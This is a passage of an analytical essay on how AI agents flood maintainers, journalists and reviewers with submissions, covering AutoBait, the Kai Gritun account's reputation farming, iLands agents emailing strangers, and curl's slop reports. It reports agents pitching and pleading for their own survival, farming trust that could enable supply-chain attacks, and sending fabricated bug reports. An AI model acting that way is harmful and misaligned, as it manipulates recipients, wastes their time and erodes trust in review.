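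Generating a slide cost 4 cents, so the longest articles, at 56 slides, cost $2.24. Each slide could hold eight advertisements, or 448 across the whole article. At an assumed price of $1 per thousand advertisements shown, five visitors who clicked through to the end would cover the cost. Many visitors would leave sooner, but the advertisements also changed every few seconds, which gave the site more of them to charge for.

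The $2.24 production cost of a full-length page leaves out web addresses, hosting and whatever the operators spent on attracting visitors, so Nagornov and colleagues overstate the profit when they call everything beyond that cost pure margin. They also say that a network of this kind can produce tens of thousands of pages a month. At full length, 20,000 pages a month would cost about $540,000 a year. DoubleVerify estimated that a different network of AI-generated sites had revenue in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, according to Digiday's *AI ‘girlfriend ads’ are fueling a new wave of MFA sites*. A network with that income would lose money at 20,000 full-length pages a month, so it would have to produce shorter or fewer pages.

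AutoBait's operators published its pages on their own sites, so the pages didn't enter a reviewer's queue. Advertisers paid for worthless views, and honest publishers lost income. The exposed code shows a fixed template with blanks for the title and length, so the generation was automated, but no agent chose each step. Axios' *Fraudsters create 200+ AI slop websites in one operation* notes that such sites existed before AI, but AI made them much cheaper and quicker to produce.

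Many of the AutoBait addresses had belonged to real websites whose owners let their registrations lapse, so the operators gained an established history and some existing traffic. A new account on a code-hosting site has to build its own history, and agents can now do that work.

### Reputation: Kai Gritun

In February 2026 Nolan Lawson, who maintains the database software PouchDB, received an email from "Kai Gritun", a self-described autonomous AI agent. The sender said it already had at least six merged pull requests in OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, and wanted to contribute to important projects. Socket, the security company where Lawson works, found that the account had opened 103 pull requests to 95 repositories in two weeks. Maintainers merged some of them, and the account then offered to do paid work (CSO Online, *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent*, 2026).

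That is about seven pull requests a day, but at least 87 of the repositories received only one. In any of those projects, the account would have looked like an ordinary newcomer. A cap on submissions per project would have stopped almost none of the pull requests, and only someone looking across projects could have seen the total.

A merged change is valuable to such a sender even if nobody pays for it, because it makes the next attempt more likely to succeed. Suppose an operator spends $2 on each of 100 pull requests and earns nothing from them directly. If the resulting record raises the chance of winning a $2,000 contract by ten percentage points, it adds $200 in expected income, and the operator breaks even.

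Socket called this reputation farming and warned that it could help someone carry out a supply-chain attack, which means slipping harmful code into software that many other programs rely on. A maintainer may check a stranger's work line by line but look less closely at work from a contributor with a long list of accepted changes. Such a record doesn't prove that an attack was planned, because someone who only wanted paid work would also have had reason to build one.

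### Can useful work be spam?

If spam means worthless material, Kai Gritun's merged changes weren't spam. Maintainers read them and chose to keep them, and the software's users benefit whatever the sender's motive. Human programmers also contribute to open-source projects to impress employers, and few maintainers would call a good repair spam because its author was looking for a job. A test of motive would also be hard to apply. Working code gives less evidence of intent than the empty npm packages do, and even for those, Wyss and colleagues say that nobody can perfectly infer the intent, because some may have been stress tests.

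The argument for calling it spam is that the sender used maintainers' time to build a credential. An account that contacts 95 projects in two weeks probably chose changes that were easy to get accepted, whether or not the projects most needed them. Maintainers who rejected its changes spent time on them and got nothing in return. A long record of merged changes used to take a lot of work to build, so it suggested that a person knew the software and would be around to fix what broke. If an operator can produce the same record for a few hundred dollars, maintainers can learn less from anyone's record, including that of a newcomer who earned it slowly.

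Both sides have a point, because a merged change can be useful even if the whole campaign wastes more time than it saves. Suppose each of the 103 pull requests took half an hour to review, or 51.5 hours in total, and maintainers merged 20. The projects would save time overall only if each merged change saved them more than about 2.6 hours of work on average. This test doesn't require guessing the sender's motive, but the maintainers of one project can't apply it because they don't see the other projects' reviews or results.

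The test also leaves out the damage to trust, which could occur even if all 103 changes were good. Matplotlib avoids the problem by refusing agents' contributions, but also loses any good ones. A project that accepts them can limit the damage by reviewing the account's next change as carefully as its first.

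## When many separate agents choose the same recipient

Kai Gritun's account spread its pull requests over 95 repositories, so hardly any project received more than one. Conversely, thousands of agents with different operators can fill one person's inbox if each sends a few messages and enough of those go to that person, even when no agent is faulty and no operator is a spammer.

Suppose N agents are running, and each has a probability a of writing to a particular person in a given week. That person can expect N × a messages per week. With 81,000 agents and a probability of 1 in 2,000, the total is about 40, or one every four hours. If the number of agents doubles, the expected number of messages doubles too, even though no agent has changed its behaviour.

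The load on each person depends on how widely the agents spread their messages. If each of the 81,000 agents sends one email a week to someone picked at random from 8.1 million people, each person hears from an agent about once every two years. If the agents send the same number of emails but all pick from the same 2,000 people, each of those people gets about 40 emails a week.

Limiting each agent does little to prevent this. A rule against contacting the same person twice doesn't help, because the 40 emails come from 40 different agents. A cap on each agent's total output reduces the recipient's email only in proportion, so cutting 40 emails a week to one would mean allowing each agent one email every 40 weeks. That cap would restrict agents just as severely when they write to people who hear from no other agent.

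### iLands, September 2026

The best-documented case involves iLands, a platform that the company PawLogic launched in late July 2026. Users create an agent without programming by giving it a name, a purpose and a personality. The agent runs continuously and keeps a memory of its actions. According to PawLogic's *iLands launches* (2026), reasoning, communication and tool use all consume tokens, which on iLands are units of credit, and an agent that runs out goes dormant. Owners can buy more tokens, or the agent can earn them by selling services to people or to other agents.

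By September, many iLands agents were looking for customers by email. In Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026), freelance writer Ernie Smith describes receiving more than a dozen of their offers in three days, each priced at around $25. An agent named Leo Ashford corrected a myth on the error page of Smith's website, then pitched its services as a researcher. Smith resented the offers because he sells the same kind of work.

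Other newsrooms received similar mail. *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler, 2026) lists offers to fact-check an article for $20, to describe footage from exposed surveillance cameras, and to explain what an AI agent is. Three more emails from iLands agents arrived in the few hours it took to write the article. At Futurism, *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) reports more than a dozen emails from self-declared AI agents in six weeks. An agent called Yun wrote in one of them that its service listing had received no orders in 26 days.

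Researchers heard from the agents too. Mint (2026), summarising a report in Nature, says that an iLands agent asked Adrian Barnett, of Queensland University of Technology, for data on potentially fraudulent research papers. Barnett refused because he couldn't tell who might end up with such sensitive data. An agent also offered Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, an AI-generated portrait for $20, which it said was vital to its survival.

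Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University who works on AI consciousness, has given three counts of the emails he received:

- In a post on X, which Koebler quoted on 15 September, he put the number at 30 or more. Some had arrived within half an hour of each other.
- In an email to 404 Media, published in the same article, he estimated about 40 over the past week. He had first noticed them on 9 September.
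- In the Nature report of 25 September, as Mint summarises it, he said he had received more than 50 in one week.

These counts don't establish that the flow was growing. The first has no stated period, and the third is for a week whose date isn't in the summaries of the Nature report. The counts would also vary by chance. If agents chose independently and Sebo received 40 emails a week on average, about 95% of weeks would bring between 28 and 53.

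The number of agents behind these emails is also uncertain. Mint gives the platform's own figure of more than 81,000 active agents on 25 September, while Inc. Russia, summarizing the same Nature report, gives about 70,000. By 23 October the iLands home page showed 77,508. iLands counts agents as active if they are in normal or low-power mode, so many may never send an email. If only 5,000 did, Sebo's 40 emails would mean that one in 125 of them had chosen him that week.

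Kaixin Tang, the founder of iLands, apologised to Sebo on X and wrote, "Our review found no platform directive or human orchestration behind these emails." Tang added that the burden on recipients was just as real. iLands had added an unsubscribe option and was still reviewing rate limits, controls to stop contact, and duplicate removal across agents.

### Why the choices coincide

Agents that never communicate can still pick the same person if they run on the same model. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, Schneier (2026), a well-known writer on computer security, suspects that this is partly why agents write to him. He supposes that the models' training data marks him as someone to contact with random security problems, which he has noticed people do too. One of the two emails he published came from an agent running on Claude that had 24 hours to turn $4.75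 into $10. If Schneier is right, every agent running on the same model starts with much the same list of names. According to Inc. Russia, the agents on iLands use models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, so tens of thousands of agents may share a handful of such lists.

Operators also give their agents similar instructions. In *Laying it on thick*, the novelist Robin Sloan (2026) described a sharp rise in emails that linked a new project to his work. He guessed that they came from a prompt to find 500 writers, bloggers and YouTubers and send each a customised message. If 1,000 operators used that prompt and their agents drew on the same 10,000 people, each person would receive 50 emails on average, each from a different operator.

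Search tools narrow the choice further, because agents that enter similar queries get similar results. On 18 August, the founder of a database program called DB Pro, who writes as Jay, mentioned the program in a Hacker News thread with more than a thousand comments. *I Posted on Hacker News. Two AI Agents Emailed Me* describes how two agents found his comment and later emailed him on the same day. One was an iLands agent offering competitor research for $20, and the other did marketing for a company called Organ. Jay found both messages relevant and open about their origin, but he worried that an agent can repeat the work for the next person as soon as it has finished with him.

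Finally, some people's published work makes them an obvious choice for agents. Nearly all the emails to Sebo began by mentioning his research, and most went on to ask for donations or paid work. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are now emailing researchers on their own* reports that Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, received a request to fund an agent's continued existence. An agent looking for someone who might care whether it keeps running will find few candidates. Suppose 1% of 81,000 agents look for such a person each week, and each emails one of the same 20 people. Those people would get about 40 emails each on average, the number Sebo reported to 404 Media.

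### Testing the founder's statement

Read literally, Tang's statement is plausible. Shared models, prompts and search results could lead many agents to Sebo without anyone telling them to write to him. Even the emails that arrived within half an hour of each other fit this explanation. If 40 emails a week arrive at random times, about one gap in nine will be shorter than half an hour, or four or five a week. Still, the finding comes from the company's own review.

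The statement also leaves out the incentive built into the platform. PawLogic's launch announcement describes scarcity as a natural constraint rather than a forced script, but people at the company decided that every action would use tokens and that an agent with an empty balance would go dormant. An agent therefore doesn't need an instruction to email strangers, because selling something to a stranger is one of the few ways it can keep running without its owner's money. Yun wrote in an email to Futurism that the draining token budget "makes looking for work a survival mechanic for me". The agents also write from addresses on the platform's domain.

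The incentive could also strengthen. PawLogic says that agents store the results of their work in memory and turn successful methods into reusable skills, so one cold email that leads to a sale may lead agents to send more. On 23 October, more than a month after Tang's apology, the company was publicising one such success on the iLands home page. An agent called Pip had written to the philosopher Henry Shevlin looking for work and received a paid commission.

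Tang told Nature, however, that owners still buy about 80% of the tokens, according to Inc. Russia, so most agents probably don't depend on sales to strangers. But one person would get 40 emails a week if only one agent in 2,000 wrote to them, and the agents whose owners have stopped paying could easily account for that many. Agents can also send unwanted mail when they have no balance to protect. In December 2025, as Simon Willison recounts, the programmer Rob Pike received an unsolicited and unwelcome thank-you email from AI Village, a non-profit's project that gives agents computers and open-ended goals.

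PawLogic could measure how much the incentive matters by giving a randomly chosen group of agents enough free tokens to keep running, then comparing how many cold emails they and the other agents send. If the group with free tokens sent far fewer, that would show that a shortage of tokens drives much of the mail. If both groups sent similar numbers, the models' habits and the owners' instructions would be more likely causes. The instructions matter in either case, because an owner who tells an agent to earn money has influenced its emails without orchestrating them. The emails alone don't show what any particular owner intended.

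### When many people find the same bug

Separate agents can also make the same discovery. If many people run similar tools on the same software, they will find many of the same bugs, and each may file a report without knowing about the others.

Suppose a program contains 100 bugs that a popular tool can detect, and each run finds any given bug with probability 0.3. The first person to run the tool reports about 30 bugs, all new to the maintainers. The second also reports about 30, but about nine of them are duplicates. Only about one in 25 of the tenth person's reports describes a new bug. If 50 people run the tool, each sends only about 30 reports, all of which may be correct, but the maintainers receive about 1,500 reports of at most 100 bugs.

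If recognising a duplicate takes 15 minutes, the 1,400 surplus reports use up 350 hours. Matching can be slow because two reports may describe different symptoms of the same fault, and an AI model will word each report differently. Senders can't always check for duplicates first. Projects usually keep security reports private until they have a fix, so that attackers can't use them, and someone who finds the same fault later won't see the earlier report on the public list.

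Agents sent emails to newsrooms in September 2026, and Koebler writes that one popular subject was that agents weren't making any money. One subject line offered 404 Media a story tip that agents were selling and almost nobody was buying, and another offered an agent's view of the agent labour market. Yun wrote to Futurism about its lack of orders. These agents were probably all reporting the same fact, which each had learned from its own failure to sell anything. An editor could use the first such tip, but the tenth adds little even if it is true. The two agents that found Jay's comment are a smaller example, although they offered him different services.

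These cases show that separate agents converge on the same material, but not how often they report the same bug. That depends on how similar their tools are. In the example above, the 50 people would submit no duplicates if each person's tool found different bugs.

### Limits that count by recipient

To limit the total, someone has to count messages by recipient. A platform can do this for its own agents if all their mail passes through its servers. If iLands allowed only two unsolicited emails a week to any one address, Sebo would receive two instead of 40, whether the platform had 81,000 agents or a million.

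The platform would still have to decide which two to send. Accepting the first two would favour the fastest agents, while choosing the most useful would require someone, or another model, to judge all 40. The platform should also check the limit before an agent starts writing. Otherwise, 38 agents would spend tokens on emails that can't go out, and would then need a sale even more. An agent that can't email someone may try another address or channel. By 23 October, 5,210 iLands agents had acted on X at least once, so the limit would have to apply to each person across all channels, which is harder than counting emails to one address.

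Koebler confirmed that the unsubscribe link iLands added lets recipients stop either an individual email or all email from the platform. Only the second option does much to reduce the number of emails they receive. If each agent writes once, blocking one that has already written prevents nothing, and thousands of others can still write. The full block takes effect only after the first email, and it also shuts out any agent the recipient might have wanted to hear from.

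Limits on each platform don't cap the total one person receives. If ten platforms each allow two emails a week to the same person, that person can still receive 20. Koebler found that 404 Media's mail came from many unrelated senders, including an AI-run record label and an agent selling a $399 audit of the site's rules for crawlers. A do-not-contact list shared between platforms would let a person opt out once. It could store a hash of each address so that spammers couldn't use the list as a directory, although anyone who already had an address could test whether it was on the list. But an operator can run an agent outside any platform. Kudzu said it ran on a laptop, and Schneier's correspondent had set up its own mail server, so neither would have to consult the list.

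The recipient's email provider can count messages from all these senders, including those that ignore the list. It could put agents' emails in a separate folder or deliver only a few a day. It would have to recognise them first, which is easy while agents identify themselves in the subject line, as those writing to Futurism did. But a filter that relied on this disclosure would give operators a reason to drop it.

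Removing duplicates across agents works best when many messages carry the same information. A platform could combine ten tips about agents' poor sales into one email and list the senders. A filter that compares meaning could do this, but it might merge two messages that differ in an important detail. Removing duplicates would not have helped Jay, because his two emails contained different offers.

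For bug reports, grouping duplicates is safer than capping the number per recipient. A journalist who receives only two of 40 sales pitches loses little, but the third report to reach a software project in a week may describe its most serious flaw. The project could group reports by the affected code and the steps that trigger the fault, then check one from each group. In the example above, perfect grouping would leave at most 100 of the 1,500 reports to check, without missing any of the bugs.

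## Why correct submissions can still do harm

Even after maintainers group duplicate reports, they may have too many distinct bugs to check. At the curl project, good security reports replaced the junk and came in faster than maintainers could handle them, according to Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*. Maintainers can use queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, to estimate how much each extra submission delays the others.

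### The simplest queue

Suppose submissions arrive at an average rate of λ a week and reviewers can finish μ a week. The simplest standard model, called the M/M/1 queue, rests on four assumptions:

- Submissions arrive at random, independently of one another, and the average rate stays the same.
- Review times also vary at random around a constant average. They follow an exponential distribution, in which short reviews are common and very long ones are rare.
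- A single reviewer, or a team working as one, takes submissions in the order they arrive.
- Nobody withdraws a submission, and the queue can grow to any length.

If λ is below μ, the mean time from submission to decision, including the review itself, is

1/(μ − λ)

If a platform's reviewers can finish ten submissions a week, the mean time to a decision is 1.4 days with five arrivals a week, one week with nine, and two weeks with 9.5. Going from five arrivals to nine adds less than six days, but the next half a submission a week adds another seven.

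Even at nine arrivals a week, the reviewers are idle 10% of the time. A queue still forms because submissions arrive unevenly, and reviewers can't use a slow day to review work that hasn't arrived yet.

At 12 arrivals a week the formula no longer applies, because the reviewers never catch up and the backlog grows by two a week.

### The delay one submission causes for others

The average number of submissions in the system equals the arrival rate multiplied by the mean time each one spends there, which gives λ/(μ − λ). At nine arrivals a week that is nine submissions, so the senders together do nine weeks of waiting every week. Differentiating with respect to λ gives the waiting that one more submission adds:

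1/(μ − λ) + λ/(μ − λ)²

Here 1/(μ − λ) is the new submission's own wait, and λ/(μ − λ)² is the extra waiting it causes everyone else. Odoni (2006), in *Queueing Systems*, splits the cost of airport congestion the same way.

At nine arrivals a week, one more submission waits a week and adds a total of nine weeks to other people's waits, spread over many small delays. An average review takes a tenth of a week, so the total is the same as if 90 later submissions each waited for one extra review. At five arrivals a week, the extra submission adds only 1.4 days in total to others' waits, the same as its own wait. At 9.5, it adds 38 weeks.

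The formula applies whether or not the submission is correct, and the sender has no reason to consider the delay it describes. Jacobovic and Levering (2023), in *Minimizing the externalities variance in a LCFS-PR M/G/1 queue under various constraints*, trace this point to classical work on queues, in which people deciding whether to join ignore the delay they cause, and a toll is a plausible remedy. Just as the spammer ignored the reviewer's time, an honest sender usually ignores other people's waiting. If a week's delay costs each of the other senders $5, an extra submission at nine arrivals a week costs them $45 in total.

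Airports show how much a small change in volume can matter. LaGuardia in New York handled about 1,050 take-offs and landings per weekday in early 2000. After a change in the law, airlines had added more than 300 a day by November, and Odoni describes the result as virtual gridlock. The authorities then held a lottery for slots, which did not require them to identify the least useful flights. It cut traffic by about 10%, and delays fell sharply.

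### Once the queue is full

Submissions can quickly exceed a team's capacity to review them. The team behind the encryption software OpenSSL told Infosecurity Magazine (*How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*) that its security inbox had gone from about nine reports and enquiries a month to about 70. A team able to handle 20 a month would have been idle more than half the time before the increase, but afterwards its backlog would grow by about 50 a month.

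When reviewers are at full capacity, another submission doesn't increase the number they finish. In the earlier example, they finish reviewing 10 a week whether 12 or 13 arrive. The 13th adds value only if they review it instead of a worse one.

Suppose the reviewers pick ten submissions a week at random, and the average submission is worth v. Their week's work is then worth 10v on average, however many submissions arrive. A thirteenth submission of average value adds only delay. One worth v + d has a 10 in 13 chance of review, so it changes the expected total by 10d/13. If d is negative, the total falls, even if the submission is correct. For example, a correct report of a trivial bug can take the place of a correct report of a dangerous one.

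Some correct reports may be worth very little to maintainers. Valsorda (2026), who led the security team for the programming language Go, argues in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* that maintainers can now run the same AI models as the people who send them reports, and that the hard part is working out which findings are real. If he is right, a report from a popular tool saves the maintainers only the cost of running that tool.

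Better triage makes extra submissions more useful, because reviewers can pick the best ten instead of a random ten. Lawford (2026), in *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap*, gives a formula for authors choosing among their own papers that works equally well for a platform. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the ranking is perfect, the best K of M submissions have an average value of

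1 − (K + 1)/(2(M + 1))

The best ten of 12 submissions average 0.58, and the best ten of 40 average 0.87. This comparison assumes ranking takes no time. If ranking each submission takes a twentieth as long as a full review (12 minutes for a four-hour review), reviewers have less time for full reviews as volume rises.

| Submissions a week | Full reviews after triage | Average value of those reviewed | Total value |
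|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9 | 0.76 | 6.9 |
| 40 | 8 | 0.89 | 7.1 |
| 60 | 7 | 0.93 | 6.5 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.97 | 4.9 |
| 200 | 0 | – | 0 |

Picking ten at random without triage would give a total of 5.0, so at 100 submissions a week even perfect triage does slightly worse than no triage. The platform could keep the total at 7.1 by drawing 40 at random, sorting those and closing the other 60 without reading them, but many good submissions would then go unread.

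A proposal for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS shows how much time sorting submissions can take. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) estimates that reviewing the 30,709 papers the conference received in 2026 took 184,000 hours, three-quarters of it spent on papers that were rejected. Under the proposal, an automated check turns back the least ready papers, other authors rank short summaries of the rest, and only 300 papers in every 1,000 get full reviews. In a simulation, the total falls from 6,000 hours per 1,000 papers to 3,400, but ranking the summaries takes 1,600 of those hours. Nobody has measured how reliably people would rank the summaries.

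Reviewers make mistakes, so a submission can displace a better one by luck. NeurIPS has twice sent a sample of papers to two separate committees, and each time the second committee rejected about half of the papers the first had accepted. In the simulation by Arbuzov and colleagues, a paper from the bottom half has only a 5% chance of acceptance under the present system, but these papers are so numerous that they make up about a tenth of those accepted.

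### Slower rejections, buried reports and tired reviewers

The queue model treats μ as a constant, but good submissions can lower it because they take longer to assess. An experienced maintainer may take 15 minutes to reject an obvious junk report, which allows 160 in a 40-hour week. If each plausible report takes four hours, the maintainer can assess only ten. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), a talk by curl's lead developer, estimates that every report takes hours to days, and that better ones take longer. Stenberg also quotes an example from the company Contrast Security in which an AI scan of a large application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Checking them at half an hour each would cost $128,000, about $400 for every dollar spent on the scan.

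Code changes show a smaller effect. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code than with human-written code. Review time may not rise in proportion to rounds, but if it did and all the code came from AI, a capacity of ten reviews a week would fall to 8.9, too low to keep up with nine submissions a week.

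A long backlog can also hide an urgent submission. Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (2026) describes security company Tuskira's analysis of flaws found by Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. Over about nine weeks, the programme reported 1,596 verified vulnerabilities to open-source projects, or about 25 a day. Outside firms confirmed 90.8% of the subset they checked. Credited repairs averaged about 1.5 a day, and only about 6% of the reported flaws had a patch when Tuskira counted.

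At that rate, the remaining 1,500 would take about 1,000 days. The actual time is probably shorter, because the flaws are spread over hundreds of projects that work in parallel, some maintainers publish fixes without crediting the report, and repairs always lag behind discoveries. Maintainers acknowledged half the reports within about five hours, so most of the delay came after they had opened them. The model also tended to rate flaws as more serious than maintainers did, which makes it harder to tell which to fix first.

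Tired or hurried reviewers make more mistakes. *Towards A Sustainable Future for Peer Review in Software Engineering* (2026) says that the growth in papers often forces reviewers into quick judgements that are less thorough and less fair. Bergstrom and Gross (2026) describe a feedback loop in which less accurate review leads more authors to submit to journals that would once have been out of reach, and the extra papers make review less accurate still. In the spammer's calculation, hurried review raises p, the chance of success, for weak work.

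The size of this effect is uncertain. Tang, Handfield and Garcia (2026) calculate in *Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?* that doubling the random error in review scores would lower the quality of accepted papers by 22%. They also show that rejecting some papers at random before review could raise quality, if reviewers become accurate enough when they have less to read. But in their main example, removing 10% of the papers cuts the error by 57% (1 − 0.9^8), which seems a lot to expect from reading nine papers instead of ten.

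Reviewers can also stop reviewing. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) cites industry figures showing that researchers accepted 43% of invitations to review in 2018 and 22% in 2024. The number of invitations more than doubled over the period covered by the data, so the number accepted may have hardly changed, but finding a reviewer for any one paper has clearly become harder. An author writing for The Scholarly Kitchen (2026) waited ten months for comments, and the editor had obtained only one review.

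Good contributors may leave too. According to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026), security researcher Shubham Shah said that companies now take far longer to act on legitimate reports. He can't see himself continuing to send original work to some of the programmes he has helped for a decade. If people like him stop while automated senders continue, the average value of the queue falls even if no submission gets worse.

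A submission that passes review can still create work for years. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* points out that a contributor may get the credit for a change while the maintainer has to look after it. Suppose a team has 40 hours a week, spends four on each review and accepts five changes a week, each of which needs an hour of upkeep a year. After a year, the 260 accepted changes take up five hours a week, which reduces the team's capacity from ten reviews a week to 8.75. After two years, it is 7.5. In *GitHub Is Thinking About Killing Pull Requests*, Danjou argues that when code takes little effort to write, the value of a contribution depends on whether its sender understands the project and will still be around to maintain it.

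### When extra volume does no harm

These harms shrink if each submission takes less work to review. At 12 submissions a week, doubling review capacity from 10 to 20 a week would stop the queue from growing and bring the mean decision time below a day. If submissions also doubled, from nine to 18 a week, the mean decision time would still halve to 3.5 days. *Tenure Under Pressure* (2025), which simulates a rise in AI-written papers, likewise concludes that much of the backlog would disappear if journals could accept more papers in proportion to the rise in submissions, but it considers a large expansion of human reviewing unrealistic.

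AI may be able to supply some of that review capacity. The AAAI-26 conference added an AI review to the human reviews of each of the 22,977 papers in its full review phase (*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026)). In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours scoring individual criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in Nature-family journals. GPT-5.2 scored higher than each paper's top-rated human reviewer on a combined measure of correctness, significance and evidence. An AI reviewer also raised 27.1% of the points that a given human had raised, about the same as another human (25.8%).

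Even when a review's criticisms are good, someone has to decide what to do about them. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 89% of developers reported checking whether AI comments on the code they were reviewing were valid. The results did not support the idea that AI review removes the difficulties caused by AI-driven volume. These results are correlational, though, and teams may have turned to AI review because they were already overloaded.

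The sender can also do the checking. GitHub and Microsoft turned thousands of raw AI findings into 99 checked reports for six open-source projects, an average of 16 or 17 each, according to Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*. The two large companies discarded the rest so that the maintainers didn't have to.

Some submissions don't need individual review. For example, a weather service that averages readings from home sensors can add 10,000 more to the average. Research papers are harder to handle this way, but the Research on Research Institute (2026) argues against giving every piece of research the same peer review. It proposes combining integrity checks, reproducibility checks and continuing discussion among researchers. The risk is that the work falls to someone else, as it did when npm let anyone publish packages and left security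 companies to find the spam.

Readers can sometimes filter submissions themselves. An unopened paper in a searchable archive takes almost none of their time. But if 1,000 subscribers to a daily email list each spend 30 seconds deciding to skip a paper, they lose more than eight hours in total, twice the length of a four-hour review. Good papers can also compete with each other for attention. Lawford cites a study of working papers from the National Bureau of Economic Research in the United States, which found that when more came out in the same week, each received less media coverage and did worse in later publication and citations. Readers also can't filter security reports that have to stay private until there is a fix.

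A high volume of submissions would do much less harm if a platform could see the quality of each one without reading it. In Achim's model of peer review, as research becomes easier to produce, the amount of verified knowledge eventually stops growing and can fall, because weaker researchers find it easier to imitate stronger ones. When the editor can observe quality directly, making research easier to produce never reduces verified knowledge, because an extra submission either replaces a worse one or ranks below the others.

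### Where the simple model misleads

Real submissions often arrive in bursts, for example before a conference deadline or after the release of an AI model that finds new kinds of bugs. Suppose 20 submissions arrive together every four weeks, still an average of five a week. If each review takes exactly a tenth of a week, the last submission waits two weeks and the average wait is just over a week. The M/M/1 formula gives an average wait of 1.4 days for the same average rate.

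Submissions also wait longer when review times vary more, even if the average review time stays the same. At nine arrivals a week, a submission waits 0.9 weeks on average before its review begins. If every review took the same time, the average wait would be half as long. If most reviews took minutes and a few took days, so that the standard deviation was three times the mean, the average wait would be 4.5 weeks. Review times could easily vary this much in a mixture of junk and serious security reports.

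Ten reviewers who each finish one review a week have the same combined capacity as one reviewer who finishes ten, but they can't be expected to decide on a submission in 1.4 days, because each review takes a week on average. The formula therefore underestimates a team's time to a decision when the queue is short, though it correctly predicts that the backlog grows once arrivals exceed ten a week.

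The model overstates the delay for urgent submissions if reviewers take those first. Suppose one in ten submissions is urgent, and reviewers can recognise it at once and take it next. At nine arrivals a week, urgent submissions get a decision in 1.4 days on average instead of seven, while the average for the others rises only to 7.6 days. This gain depends on recognising urgency, and an agent seeking a quick answer has a strong incentive to mark its submission as urgent. If senders mark nine in ten submissions as urgent and the reviewers believe them, those submissions take four days on average.

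Reviewers may also speed up when the queue grows. At 9.5 arrivals a week, finishing 11 reviews a week instead of ten cuts the mean time to a decision from two weeks to less than five days, so reading even slightly faster is tempting. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) saw something similar at a software company that set out to double the number of code changes its engineers completed. The number of changes per reviewer roughly doubled, automated review came to cover more changes than human review did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment.

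The share of changes that engineers later reversed and the rate of fixes after approval both stayed flat, so there was no sign that the lighter review had let in more faulty code. Some of the earlier review may have been unnecessary. But the company's reviewers were checking the work of colleagues they could question the next day. An open platform takes a bigger risk when it approves a stranger's work without comment.

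## Evidence from curl and other software projects

Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, has been writing about AI-generated security reports since they began to arrive in 2023. In *The pressure* (Stenberg, 2026), he says curl has about 30 billion installations, in products including phones, cars and printers, so a flaw in it can affect many people.

A team of seven checked the reports as of September 2025 and usually sent a first reply within an hour, according to *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025). Deciding whether a report was right took from hours to several days and usually involved more than one member. If the team confirms a vulnerability, it rates the severity as low, medium, high or critical, prepares a fix and publishes a description under a CVE number, which identifies the flaw in a public catalogue. Many other reports describe bugs that don't affect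 security, and some describe nothing wrong.

### Junk reports and the end of the bounty

In April 2019 curl began paying for reports through HackerOne, a website that handles them for many organisations. Rewards ranged from $500 for a low-severity flaw to $10,000 for a critical one, according to *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026). By the start of 2024 the project had received 415 reports, of which 64 (15.4%) were vulnerabilities and 77 (18.6%) were mostly ordinary bugs. Stenberg could usually dismiss the remaining two-thirds quickly.

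AI made bad reports take longer to dismiss. On 28 December 2023 someone reported a memory error in curl's WebSocket code, in good English and with a proposed fix. Stenberg read the code three times in 19 minutes without finding the error, then questioned the sender until he was sure there was no error. In May 2025 another report described an attack on curl's HTTP/3 code and included output from a debugger. The function named in the report wasn't in curl, and the debugger output was fake. Stenberg told the audience at FOSDEM, an open-source conference, that he had wasted far too much time on this report.

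That same month he began asking everyone who reported a flaw whether they had used AI, and banning anyone who sent slop. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, he wrote that curl had yet to receive a single valid report made with AI's help. Brockmeier writes that the question worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting they had used AI. Banned users could open new accounts, and public shaming helped only a little.

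The share of reports that the curl team confirmed as vulnerabilities fell below 5% in 2025. The team was receiving three or four reports a week that September, which at 5% would mean about nine vulnerabilities a year. In his newsletter of 27 December 2025, Stenberg counted nine reports in one week, one of them valid. AI had made almost all of them longer than necessary, and the longest was 736 lines long.

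AI tools could already find real bugs in curl when someone used them with care. In autumn 2025 the security researcher Joshua Rogers sent Stenberg a long list of possible problems from several such tools to look through. Stenberg soon merged 22 fixes, and Willison later counted 49 completed changes that credited the list. The bugs were mostly small, and Rogers did not claim a reward for each one.

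The bounty ended on 31 January 2026, after 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and more than $100,000 in rewards. Stenberg hoped that ending it would remove the incentive for invented reports. He had considered charging people to submit, but thought international payments and refunds would create more work and a fee would put off some people with real findings.

He also moved reports from HackerOne to GitHub, which turned out to be a mistake. GitHub emailed the full text of confidential reports, gave the team nowhere to discuss a report without its sender seeing, and had no labels for marking slop. On 1 March curl went back to HackerOne but still paid no rewards.

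On 4 February, Stenberg said that ending the bounty might not make much difference. By the time he announced the return to HackerOne, he thought submissions had fallen substantially, but wondered whether this was because senders hadn't found the new address.

### Better reports, and more of them

The low-quality reports did not come back when curl returned to HackerOne. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026), written in April, states that the share of valid reports had recovered to about 15–16%, slightly above its level before AI. Reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and almost all showed signs of AI use. More of the invalid reports also pointed to an ordinary bug.

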